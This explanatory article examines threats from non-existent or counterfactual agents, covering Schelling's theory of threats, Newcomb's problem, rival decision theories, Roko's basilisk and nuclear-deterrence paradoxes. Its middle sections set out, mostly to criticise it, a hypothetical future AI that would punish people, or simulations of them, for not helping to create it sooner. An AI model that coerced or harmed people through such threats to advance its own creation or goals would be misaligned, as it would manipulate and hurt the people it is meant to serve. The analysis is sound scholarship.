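# Threats made by non-existent or counterfactual agents

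## What gives a threat force, and the ways an agent can fail to exist

A threat usually involves two parties that both exist, such as a robber and a shopkeeper. Some arguments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, drop this condition. In these arguments, the agent that would do the harm does not exist yet, will exist only if the people it threatens help create it, or belongs to a course of events that never happened. Proponents hold that such an agent can still give people a reason to do what it wants. Critics answer that an agent that does not exist cannot do anything to anyone, and that once it does exist, it has no further use for the threat.

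From the 1950s, game theorists studied why threats between people succeed or fail. They found that much of the difficulty was in convincing the target that the threatener would carry out a punishment that also hurt the threatener. From 1969, philosophers argued in print about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. That puzzle matters to this dispute as much as the theory of threats does, because an agent that does not exist cannot send a letter or show a weapon. Any pressure it exerts has to come from what it and its target can work out about each other.

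### A threat between two people

Suppose Ann tells her neighbour Bob that she will smash his car's windscreen unless he pays her $100. A new windscreen would cost him $1,000. Smashing the old one would cost Ann money too, perhaps $50 to treat a cut hand. Ann is the threatener and Bob is the target. Her threat is a policy of harming him if he refuses a demand, where harming him also leaves her worse off.

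That last condition matters most. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat as the assertion that, if the other party acts in a certain way, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. He suggests the word "warning" for cases where one would want to do it. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police gives a warning, because she would want to call them anyway; if she says that she will shoot him, she makes a threat. A warning works as soon as the other party hears it and sees that it is true, but a threat needs more because, as Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the threatener has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after. Before Bob answers, Ann wants his money and has no interest in smashing his windscreen. After he refuses, she has lost the $100 and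 smashing the glass would only cost her another $50, which Bob can work out as well as she can.

Leverage is how far a threat moves the target's choice from what it would be if he knew the threat to be empty. If Bob already meant to give Ann $100 for her birthday, she has no leverage over him, however much she frightens him. The economist Roger Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, gives the quantity on which leverage depends: the probability that the threatener will punish after a refusal, minus the probability that she will punish anyway. Write *p* for the first probability, *q* for the second, *h* for the harm and *c* for the cost of giving in. A target who only wants to keep his expected losses down gives in when

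(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *c*.

With Ann's figures, Bob has a financial reason to pay only if the difference between *p* and *q* exceeds 10 percentage points. If he thinks she is so angry that she has a 60% chance of smashing the windscreen when he pays and a 65% chance when he does not, paying costs him $100 but saves only $50 in expected damage, so he keeps his money. Every threat therefore includes a promise of restraint if the target yields, and doubting that promise weakens the target's reason to yield just as doubting the threat does.

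Credibility, *p* in the formula, is how confident the target is, on the evidence he has, that the harm will follow a refusal. A large harm, *h*, can make up for a small probability. If *q* is zero and *p* is one in a thousand, a harm above $100,000 would still lead Bob to give up his $100. This matters for absent agents because there is no limit to the harm that someone can imagine them doing. Schelling thought a threat was too large only if its size made the target disbelieve it, as a threat of atomic destruction for a small misdemeanour might. Raising *h* can therefore lower *p*.

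Ann can raise *p* by lying about what she would lose by carrying out the threat, or by acting mad with anger. In Schelling's example, a stranger turns up at a house and demands $10, threatening to knife himself on the doorstep if the owner refuses. Bloodshot eyes improve his chances of being paid. Sincerity alone is not enough, because, as Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* notes, nations have made threats in earnest and then changed their minds when the time came. Commitment is more dependable. A commitment is an arrangement or disposition that makes an agent act later as planned, even when acting otherwise would then be better for the agent. Ann might make a legally binding bet with a third party under which she forfeits $200 if Bob refuses and she leaves his windscreen whole. If Bob then refuses, she smashes it, because she would lose $50 by doing so and $200 by not doing so. A forfeit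 of $30 would be useless, since she would rather pay it than cut her hand.

Schelling lists many devices of this kind, such as staking one's reputation, handing the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, or driving too fast to stop. Bob might get around such a device by finding the other party to Ann's bet and paying him a little to release her. But when a commitment holds, the more certain it is that harm would follow a refusal, the less likely anyone is to do the harm, because the target gives in, in which case Ann never pays the $50.

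The remaining requirements are timing and communication, and they are the hardest for a non-existent agent to meet. Schelling describes a threat as a commitment to a strategy for *second* move, in which the threatener responds after the target acts. But the threatener has to make the commitment before the target acts, and the target has to know of it. A kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot collect a ransom. A target can protect himself by being out of town or visibly too obstinate to listen, but only until the threatener has committed herself. After that, his obstinacy only brings the harm on both of them. An agent that will exist in the future automatically has the second move, since everything the target does now comes first, but it has no way to bind itself beforehand or to tell him that it has done so.

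### Five kinds of absence

"Non-existent" covers several situations that have little in common. They differ in what, if anything, could connect the threatener's conduct to the target's choice.

The mildest case is an agent that will exist later whatever the target does. Imagine a tribunal that will open in thirty years, with judges who are not yet born, and that will spend more money than it can recover on pursuing people who sell timber from a protected forest today. The sellers can affect the judges through ordinary causation, because the sales leave records that the judges will read. The judges can't send a message back, so a seller can learn of the threat only by predicting what they will do, unless somebody alive now passes a statute or endows a fund for the prosecutions. That person has then made the commitment on the absent agent's behalf, and the case is close to Ann and Bob's.

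Some threateners will exist only if their targets help create them. Suppose an exile movement asks for volunteers to found a state, and everyone expects that the state, once founded, would go to the expense of tracking down those who heard the call and stayed at home. If they all stay at home, there will be no state to track them down. Refusing can therefore remove the threat as well as defy it, but how much one person's refusal reduces the threat depends on what the others do. A man who thinks that joining would raise the movement's chance of success from 40% to 41% still faces a 40% chance of a hostile state if he declines, so his position is much like that of the timber sellers. In 2010 Roko, a user of the internet forum LessWrong, described the best-known threat of this kind, in which the threatener is a future artificial intelligence.

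The agent may also exist in another branch. On a many-worlds view of physics, a quantum event with several possible outcomes has all of them, each in a separate history, or branch, and the branches have no further contact that matters here. Suppose a measurement on an atom makes Carla the ruler of a country in one branch and leaves her a clerk in the other. Before the split, Carla knew the target well. Carla the ruler resolves to imprison the target's counterpart in her own branch if she concludes that the target, in the clerk's branch, would refuse to sell the clerk his house. No signal can pass between the branches, so any influence would have to be acausal, running through prediction or similarity of reasoning, with no causal path from one agent's act to the other's. Both would also need unusual concerns. Carla the ruler would have to want a house she will never see for a woman she will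 never meet, and the target would have to care what happens to a man who merely resembles him.

A counterfactual agent is one that would have existed, or would have acted, had some event or fact been otherwise. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to decide whether to build a certain machine. The coin lands tails, and the engineers burn the plans. Had it landed heads, the machine would have predicted whether the target would refuse to send its designers money in the event of tails, and wrecked his house if so. Unlike Carla, the machine exists nowhere, and no house is in danger anywhere. It is connected to the target through the prior, the probabilities that an agent assigns before the observations in question. Before the toss, he could have considered that heads had a probability of one half and that a reputation for refusing could have led the machine to wreck his house. Counterfactual mugging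 is a similar thought experiment in which the predictor offers a reward, rather than harm, on the other side of the coin.

Finally, the agent's existence may require a false mathematical fact. Suppose the laboratory builds its machine only if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is odd, when in fact it is even. Unlike the coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently. The only remaining connection to the agent is through ignorance, since someone who has not calculated the digit may reasonably give "odd" a probability of one half and plan on that basis. A forum post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, asks whether an agent should keep caring about such a world in proportion to that initial probability after calculation has shown the world to be impossible. The forum comment *In UDT, no Bayesian updating occurs* points out the strange consequence that, if the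 digit comes out the other way, the whole payoff lies in mathematically impossible structures.

### Choosing when somebody has already predicted the choice

In the last three of these cases the threatener never sees the target act. It responds, or would have responded, to a prediction of what he does. Philosophers have a standard problem for choices of this sort, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and which Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, brought into print. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the agent may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty if she predicted that he would take both. She has gone away, and he knows all of this.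 The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, are these:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the money is replaced with harm, the predictor becomes Carla, who has already decided the counterpart's fate based on what she thinks the target will do. In the timber tribunal case, the target predicts instead, and the judges decide after he has acted on his prediction, when their decision can't change what he sold.

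Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The opaque box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. Whatever the probability that it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so a follower of CDT takes both and, if the predictor is any good, usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of the theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality and that an agent should not copy the irrational to get the reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, although taking one box is still irrational. Similarly, Ann may have good reason to become a person who smashes windscreens when people refuse her, and still have no reason to smash this particular windscreen.

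Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn he had done. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent who takes both can expect $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. With these payoffs, he would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. The usual objection is that he confuses signs with causes. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in the arteries makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT gives up smoking, which he enjoys, because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to protect him.

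Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wanted a rule on which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if he were fixing the output of his decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, because both compute the same sum. An accurate predictor in effect has a working model of the agent's procedure in her head, so when he considers taking one box, he considers a world in which her model of him takes one box too. The lesion contains no such model, so he smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality by saying that the predictor pays for the predicted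 act, whatever reasoning leads to it. They measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well the agent does out of it, as Schwarz (2018) notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and their whole argument depends on this measure. Anyone who thinks rational acts can leave an agent poorer than irrational ones need not accept it.

An updateless agent goes further and follows the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows. The idea comes from Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes an agent as a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and perceptions, and must choose an output. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an output to every possible string, and evaluates it using its prior probabilities rather than probabilities updated on the string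 it has. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1 million in the second only if she expected the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees the million. If it follows EDT, it takes both boxes, since its choice can give it no further news about what they contain. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), define updatelessness as not conditioning on what one has observed, and treat it as part of FDT. They also show that it is separable from the rest of FDT, since an updateless version of CDT would also leave the $1,000.

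Which absent agents someone has reason to consider depends on the decision theory he follows. A follower of CDT must take the timber tribunal into account, because selling timber today would cause the prosecution, but he can ignore Carla. A follower of EDT may have to take Carla seriously if he cares about his counterpart, since his own refusal would be bad news about what she has predicted and done. He can ignore the machine that nobody built, because he knows that the coin landed tails. Only an agent who reasons from the prior has reason to consider that machine, and only one who extends the prior to mathematics would also consider the machine that depends on pi.

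### Two questions in place of one

A threat involves choices by two agents, so whether an absent agent's threat has force depends on two questions. The first is whether the target has reason to give in. That depends on how bad the harm would be, how much he would lose by complying, how much his choice bears on the probability of the harm, and whether he counts acausal influence as bearing on it. The second is whether the threatener has reason to carry out the threat after a refusal, when doing so would leave it worse off and could no longer get it what it demanded. For a machine that nobody built, the second question is what it *would* have had reason to do.

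A target who reasons well will want to answer the threatener's question before his own, because his estimate of *p* depends on it. Yet the two answers can differ. Bob may pay Ann because he wrongly believes she keeps her word whatever the consequences, in which case her threat works even though she never had reason to carry it out. Or the tribunal may open in thirty years with judges determined to punish the timber sellers, none of whom had ever imagined it would exist. The judges could do a great deal of harm, but they would have had no leverage over the sellers.

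## An agent that threatens people so that they will create it

In July 2010, Roko wrote two posts on LessWrong for people who gave money to prevent existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The first, on 22 July, was about donors who felt guilty for neglecting their families. Many of these donors hoped to help create a benevolent artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. In the second post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", published the next day, Roko suggested that this agent, once it existed, might punish them for having given too little.

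The agent he had in mind would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would collectively want if they knew more and had thought harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed this as a goal for a safe AI. Such an agent would have no taste for cruelty, and Roko's claim was that it might punish some people out of concern for everyone else. The central passage of his post survives in *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the website RationalWiki. It contains four premises and a conclusion:

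1. A future agent will want people to have created it sooner.
2. It will be able to tell who knew of it, or of the dangers it could prevent, and did not help.
3. It will have a policy of punishing those people.
4. People alive now can foresee all this.
5. Therefore, those who know of the agent have a reason to help now.

More than 150,000 people die every day, so an agent that could have saved them would regard each day's delay in its creation as a disaster. A utilitarian, who judges policies by the total good and harm they do, might accept making a thousand stingy donors suffer if fear of punishment led donors to bring the work forward by a day. Roko called this unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Later versions of the argument don't assume that the agent is benevolent, because an agent with almost any goal could do more towards it by starting earlier.

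The agent would need evidence to decide whom to punish. Bank records and old forum posts might show who had read about it and how much they gave. Roko also imagined it simulating the donors, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulations, but that threat would work only if donors cared what happened to their copies. People who had never heard of the danger would be safe, since fear of the agent could not have influenced what they did. Roko's agent demanded all of a donor's disposable income, so a woman who gave 40% of hers would be punished, while a neighbour who had never heard of the agent and gave nothing would not. Reading the argument could therefore put a person in danger. In 2011 a forum user named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

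The policy of punishment is harder to accept. Roko wrote that the agent "may have precommitted" to it, but no agent can bind itself before it exists, and critics say that punishing the donors afterwards would be a waste. Roko's answer was that the agent might be an acausal decision-maker, one that carries out even a wasteful policy because people could foresee that it would. People would have to foresee the policy in some detail, and critics doubt that any human can.

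Roko offered worried donors a cheap way to escape the threat, the "trick" of his title, which relied on the many-worlds view of physics. A donor would buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to give any winnings to AI research. In some branch his counterpart would win and donate the money, and Roko thought that this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain in every branch. It is not clear why the agent would agree. A $2 ticket with a one in 300 million chance of winning $300 million produces an average donation of $1 across the branches, so the agent would get more by demanding the $2 directly.

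### What Roko concluded, and what people took him to mean

Roko was arguing against building such an agent, but many later accounts present his argument as an attempt to raise money for AI research. Rob Bensinger pointed out the mistake in a 2015 forum post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Another user, Gerard, had remarked that threats of torture would sooner send a mob to storm the research institute than bring it donations. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to give up coherent extrapolated volition for a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger traces the misreading to a confusion in logic. Somebody who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing for Q, or may find Q intolerable and be arguing against P. Roko held that if people built this agent, it would torture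 some of them, and concluded that they should not build it.

The advice to help create the agent and the advice not to build it suit people in different positions. A donor with no say over the design cannot change the agent's policy, and may decide to donate. The designers can remove the policy, and a donor who expects them to do so has no reason to fear the threat.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comments, deleted the post and the discussion within four hours, and banned the subject from the forum until October 2015. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. The ban gave outsiders the impression that the forum's users believed the argument. In 2014 the magazine Slate described them as "freaked out" by it. The story spread further in 2018, when Elon Musk and the musician Grimes met through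 a joke about it, which The Conversation covered in *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. But other users had promptly rejected Roko's points, as Bensinger reports. RationalWiki's article says that some users took the argument seriously, but also that the deleted comments included extensive refutations of it. In a 2016 survey of the forum's past and present readers, 72% of the 1,469 people who answered the question called the argument incorrect and 5% called it correct. The other 23% accepted it but thought that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. These figures are only a rough guide because the respondents had chosen to take part. About a fifth of the respondents had felt anxious about the idea, if only for a moment, and Roko himself mentioned somebody who had nightmares about it.

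### Alice and Bob

It is easier to see how the threat is supposed to work with only two parties. Alice is alive today. Bob, here the threatener rather than Ann's neighbour, is a computer program that will start running after Alice has decided whether to leave him $1,000. She has read all of his source code and is certain that he will run one day. Bob will check whether she left the money. If she did, he will tend her garden. If she didn't, he will burn down her cabin, which is worth $50,000. Alice would rather lose $1,000 than $50,000, so she leaves the money, although Bob has never spoken to her and does not exist yet.

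The code serves the same purpose as Ann's bet with a third party. Like the timber sellers, Alice can follow CDT and still have reason to give in, because Bob will read a bank record of what she did.

If Bob follows CDT, he will read the record, see that Alice has already made her choice, and leave the cabin alone, because burning it would use up fuel and gain him nothing. Alice can work this out from his code, so she keeps her money. Roko needed Bob to follow something like timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky had proposed. Alice, working through Bob's code, is in the position of Newcomb's predictor, and this kind of Bob chooses as if his choice also determined her prediction. If he would burn the cabin, she foresees it and has a reason to pay. A programmer could get the same result by writing in an instruction to burn the cabin, but the threat would then come from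 the programmer, who does exist.

In one respect this case is much more favourable to the threatener than Roko's, because Bob will run whatever Alice does. Suppose instead that nobody else will pay for his electricity, so he will run only if she leaves him the $1,000. If she refuses, Bob will never run and cannot start a fire. If she pays, she loses $1,000 and gets somebody to tend her garden. She should therefore pay only if the gardening is worth more than $1,000 to her, whatever Bob's code threatens. So an agent whose existence depends on a single target has no leverage over that target. It can threaten someone only if somebody else is willing to create it.

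### The target's test

A real donor has neither Alice's certainty that the agent will exist nor her knowledge of what it would do. Let *p* be the chance that the agent will exist even if he refuses, *q* the chance that it then punishes him, *H* the harm and *c* the cost of helping. (In Ann's case *p* and *q* both stood for chances that she would smash the windscreen.) If helping makes him safe, and he cares only about his own losses, giving in pays only if

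*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will exist and a 1% chance that, if it does, it will punish him for not helping to create it. Helping would cost him $20,000. He should help only if the punishment would be worse for him than losing $20 million.

Some months after the ban, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned of these ideas, because of the harm they might do him, and put the probability at "more like 1/500 type numbers". If that is the value of *p* × *q*, the threat passes the test only if the harm is more than 500 times the cost. A donor who would have to give up $20,000 should therefore compare the punishment with a loss of $10 million. Prolonged torture could easily be worse than that, so the threat may well pass the test at Roko's figure.

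RationalWiki's article argues that the true probability is far lower, because the threat works only if many conditions all hold. This particular kind of agent has to come about, it has to be able to reconstruct the donor, it must have no better use for its resources than hurting the copy, and the donor must care about the copy as he cares about himself. If he gives each of these four conditions a 10% chance, given the ones before it, *p* × *q* is one in ten thousand, and the punishment has to be worse than losing $200 million. This makes the test harder to pass, but a bad enough punishment would still pass it.

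Imagining other agents does more damage to the threat. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an AI opposed to Roko's. Suppose this rival would punish people who had helped the other agent. With *p*′, *q*′ and *H*′ for its chance of existing, its chance of punishing a helper and the harm it would do, the donor should help only if

(*p* × *q* × *H*) − (*p*′ × *q*′ × *H*′) > *c*.

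However terrible the first agent's punishment is, the donor can imagine the rival inflicting an equal one. In 2020 Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because they have little to lose by it and an eternity to gain. He thought that both arguments failed because a different god might punish the believers. But the two harms cancel out only if the donor has no grounds for thinking one agent more likely than the other. He may have some, because people who build an agent would presumably prefer one that spares its builders to one that punishes them.

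The test also assumes that helping protects people from punishment. With Roko's agent, this was true only for those who gave all their disposable income. A donor who gave half would still face the full punishment from an agent he had helped to create.

### Ten possible helpers

The chance that the agent will exist depends on what other people do, and they may be making the same calculation. Suppose there are ten possible helpers, and that the agent will arise if at least five of them help. Helping costs each helper 1, whether or not the agent arises. If it does arise, it punishes everyone who refused, and the punishment costs each of them 20. Nobody wants the agent for its own sake, and they all choose at the same time. One person's results depend on how many of the other nine help:

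| Others who help | He helps | He refuses and the threat is real | He refuses and the threat is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 9 | −1 | −20 | 0 |

If exactly four others help, his help would create the agent and leave him 1 worse off, while refusing would prevent the agent and lose him nothing, so he should refuse. Fear of the punishment gives him a reason to help only when at least five others are already helping, and then the agent will be created without him.

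An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only his own choice. Nobody helping is an equilibrium, because a single helper would lose 1 and the agent would not arise anyway. If everybody helps, anyone who backed out would save 1 but would be the only one facing the agent that the other nine create. His expected loss from punishment would be 20 × *q*, where *q* is again the chance that the agent carries out the punishment. So everybody helping is an equilibrium only if the ten believe that *q* is at least 5%.

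If the ten people do believe in the punishment, no outcome between everyone helping and no one helping is stable. If seven help, each of the three who refuse would rather pay 1 than risk a punishment of 20. If three help, the agent won't be created and they are wasting their money. If exactly five help, any one of them could withdraw, which would save him money and prevent the agent from being created.

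Whether the members of the group help therefore depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose a man thinks that each of the other nine will help with the same probability, independently of the rest. If he is certain that the agent would punish him, he should help once that probability is above roughly 25%, because the chance that at least five of them will help is more than one in twenty. If he thinks the agent has only a one in ten chance of carrying out its threat, he should help only if each of the others is more likely than not to do so. A rumour that everyone else is frightened could be enough to make him help, even if none of them is.

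If all ten people refuse to help, none of them has reason to regret it, and all are better off than if they had all helped. Some forum users have compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The ten do need to trust each other to refuse, though not all of them have to be trustworthy. If six can be relied on to refuse, at most four will help, the agent will never arise, and the remaining four can ignore the threat. On the other hand, five enthusiasts who would help in any case are enough to expose the other five to it.

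Some people would have wanted Roko's agent to exist, because it was supposed to do a great deal of good. Suppose that its existence is worth 3 to each of the ten, including those who refuse to help. Even with an empty threat, there is now an equilibrium in which exactly five people help. Each of them gains 2 overall and would lose that by withdrawing, while the other five gain the full 3 without helping. If all ten come to believe in the punishment, the other five will help too. Five helpers were already enough to create the agent, so the extra help would matter to it only if, as Roko supposed, more help meant that it was created sooner.

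Even with this benefit, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to help, since one person can't create the agent alone. If all ten help, the agent has nobody to punish, so they never find out whether it would have punished someone who didn't help.

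## Why the reason to punish disappears once the agent exists

Commenters on Roko's post thought they could work out whether the agent would punish anyone before it existed. Once the agent exists, punishing a potential donor who gave nothing would not change his past choice, and it would use energy and computing time that the agent could put toward its goals. An agent that chooses its acts by their effects will therefore leave him alone. The donor can work this out while he is still deciding whether to give, so he has nothing to fear from refusing.

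The argument is especially strong for the benevolent agent Roko had in mind. Its only reason to hurt donors was to save people who would otherwise die before its creation. By the time it can hurt anybody, those people have either lived or died. The donors' suffering would then be a pure loss by the agent's own standard, since it cares about them too.

In a 2014 Reddit comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the most blatant obstacle to Roko's threat is that "there's no incentive for a future agent to follow through with the threat". He added that CDT makes this point precise, because a punishment in the future cannot physically cause a better outcome in the past. But he did not think this settled the matter. Under CDT, each player in a prisoner's dilemma played only once should betray the other, and many theorists, including Yudkowsky, have looked for a theory on which rational players could cooperate.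 He observed that most of these challenges to CDT also challenge the obvious reason for dismissing Roko. A player who cooperates and an agent that punishes each give something up for no causal benefit, so a theory that allows one may allow the other.

### Solving the game backwards

Alice and the program Bob are playing a game with two stages. She pays the $1,000 or refuses, and then he burns her $50,000 cabin or leaves it alone. Suppose that burning it would cost him $200 in fuel, and forget about the gardening. A game tree is a diagram that forks wherever a player has a choice. This one forks once for Alice and then again for Bob, which gives four possible endings:

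| Alice | Bob | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Leaves the cabin alone | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Pays | Burns the cabin | −$51,000 | +$800 |
| Refuses | Leaves the cabin alone | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses | Burns the cabin | −$50,000 | −$200 |

We solve such a game by starting with the last choice. Burning the cabin would cost Bob $200 whether or not Alice has paid, so he leaves it alone. Alice knows he will, so she refuses to pay and keeps her $1,000.

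The game also has an equilibrium in which the threat works. Suppose that Bob plans to burn the cabin if Alice refuses, and that Alice pays. She would lose another $49,000 by refusing, and Bob would gain nothing by dropping his plan, because he never has to carry it out. But if Alice did refuse, Bob would not want to burn the cabin. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the tree onwards, including points the players never reach. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium here, Alice refuses and Bob leaves the cabin alone whatever she does.

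If both players are alive at the start, a determined player could settle on a plan in advance and stick to it. Bob can't do this before Alice acts, because he makes his first choice after she has made her only one.

The result depends on Alice being confident about how Bob reasons. With these figures, she should pay if she thinks there is more than a 2% chance that he will burn a refuser's cabin at a loss.

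The result also depends on the $200. If burning the cabin cost Bob nothing, he would not care whether he did it, and the equilibrium in which Alice pays would also be subgame perfect. A very powerful agent might need very few resources to punish, but to be similarly indifferent, it would have to have no even slightly better use for them and not care about the suffering.

### Retaliation after a nuclear attack

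Governments with nuclear weapons have a similar problem, since destroying the enemy's cities will not bring back their own. In 1959 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that, to deter an attack, a country must make its enemy expect it to be "vindictive and irrational" if attacked. Zagare (2023) quotes the remark in *Double Deterrence* and regards theories of this kind as logically inconsistent.

Philosophers asked whether a rational person could intend to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to strike back, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Striking back would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might wipe out humanity, so after an attack the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it. Kavka holds that it would be right to form the intention, since this would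 very probably prevent the attack, but wrong to act on it.

He also holds that a rational and moral leader could not form the intention to retaliate. She is not moral if she doesn't accept the reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and not rational if she accepts them but is still disposed to retaliate. To protect her country, she would have to corrupt herself, perhaps through a programme of re-education, until she cared more about revenge than about innocent lives.

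Kavka's leader has moral reasons to hold back, but Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, points out that the same puzzle arises for anyone pursuing any ends, since forming an intention may serve those ends even when carrying it out would not. The philosopher David Gauthier addressed this version in 1984 and reached the opposite conclusion from Kavka. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, intending to retaliate is rational because the intention has the best expected result, and since nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, retaliating must be rational too. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that somebody who is justified in making a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

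Lewis thought that Gauthier had treated two separate acts as one. "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." It can be rational to form the intention but irrational to carry it out. MacIntosh discusses another objection, from the philosopher Mark Vorobej. Even if a government should act on whichever disposition is best for it to have, the best disposition changes when the missiles land. Beforehand, being ready to retaliate might prevent an attack. Afterwards it can only cause useless harm, so the government should get rid of it. Gauthier could reply that the government had already allowed for this outcome when it formed the intention. But as MacIntosh says, the intention could still have prevented the attack at the time it was formed, and it can't once the attack has happened.

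Gauthier had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He still thought that keeping a costly commitment could be rational, but only if keeping it left a person better off than if she had never made it. He illustrates this with a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account at midnight if she then intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By morning the money has either arrived or not, and drinking the toxin can't affect it. Gauthier says she should drink it anyway, because being rich and ill for a day is better than never having formed the intention.

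A failed threat does not pass the same test, because if Bob burns the cabin after Alice refuses, he is $200 worse off than if he had never threatened her. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a promise is costly when it succeeds and a threat is costly when it fails. The woman who has to drink the toxin has gained a million dollars from her promise to herself, while an agent that has to carry out a threat has gained nothing from making it.

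Even Gauthier's original argument would be little use to an agent that does not exist yet. Gauthier argued that retaliation was rational because the government had formed the intention to retaliate when that intention could still prevent an attack. Roko's agent cannot do the same, because by the time it forms its first intention, everyone it might have influenced has already acted.

A government can also arrange before an attack for retaliation that won't depend on its own reasoning afterwards. Kavka notes that it could hand control of its weapons to people who are eager to punish the attacker, or to machines that will retaliate automatically. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour argue that Gauthier's calculations make sense only when such earlier commitments guarantee retaliation. But somebody has to make these commitments before the attack, and an agent that does not exist can't build a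 machine, appoint a vengeful general or re-educate itself. If such an arrangement is already in place when the agent comes into existence, somebody else must have made it.

### Ways round the argument

The people who build the agent could do this on its behalf by programming it to punish everyone who refused to help and telling people about it now. This could well frighten people into helping. But the builders would have the leverage, just as a programmer who wrote Bob to burn cabins would. The builders choose the demand, and people who object can bargain with them, sue them or have them arrested.

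The builders would also have trouble making the threat credible. Suppose they announce the instruction to punish ten years before they finish the agent. By the night before they switch it on, every donor has already helped or refused, so the instruction can only waste the agent's resources. Builders who decide by consequences will delete it, and donors can foresee this when it is announced. The builders would therefore need to bind themselves, perhaps by giving a trustee the only key to that part of the code and telling him never to let them change it.

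An agent that nobody has programmed to punish might still punish to influence other people. Suppose that, after Alice, Bob will ask ten more cabin owners for $1,000 each. Burning Alice's cabin costs him $200, but he gains $1,000 if it persuades even one owner to pay who would otherwise have refused. This gives him a good reason to burn it under CDT, because the people he wants to influence have not yet made their choices. Lewis notes that there is no paradox in retaliating when it serves a real purpose, such as protecting a reputation that one has deliberately staked.

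Similarly, under Gauthier's revised theory, an act of retaliation that loses money can be rational if the policy behind it leaves the agent better off. A firm that retaliates against competitors for cutting their prices may lose money on one act, even after allowing for its reputation, but gain from the policy as a whole. If seven of the ten cabin owners pay Bob and he burns the other three cabins, he is $6,400 ahead. But if Bob threatened to burn down the power station he runs on, carrying out the threat once would cost him more than all the owners could pay. Gauthier calls this kind of threat "apocalyptic" and argues that no rational agent can sincerely make one.

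Protecting his reputation can also fail to give Bob a reason to punish. Suppose everyone knows that there are exactly ten more owners and that Bob considers only the effects of his actions. He will have no reason to burn the tenth owner's cabin, because he will have nobody left to threaten. The tenth owner will therefore refuse Bob's demand, whatever happened to the others. Burning the ninth owner's cabin would not change that, so Bob has no reason to burn it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier owner, back to Alice. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. Bob can still have a reason to burn cabins if the owners don't know which of them will be the last, or if they suspect that he might burn cabins even at a loss.

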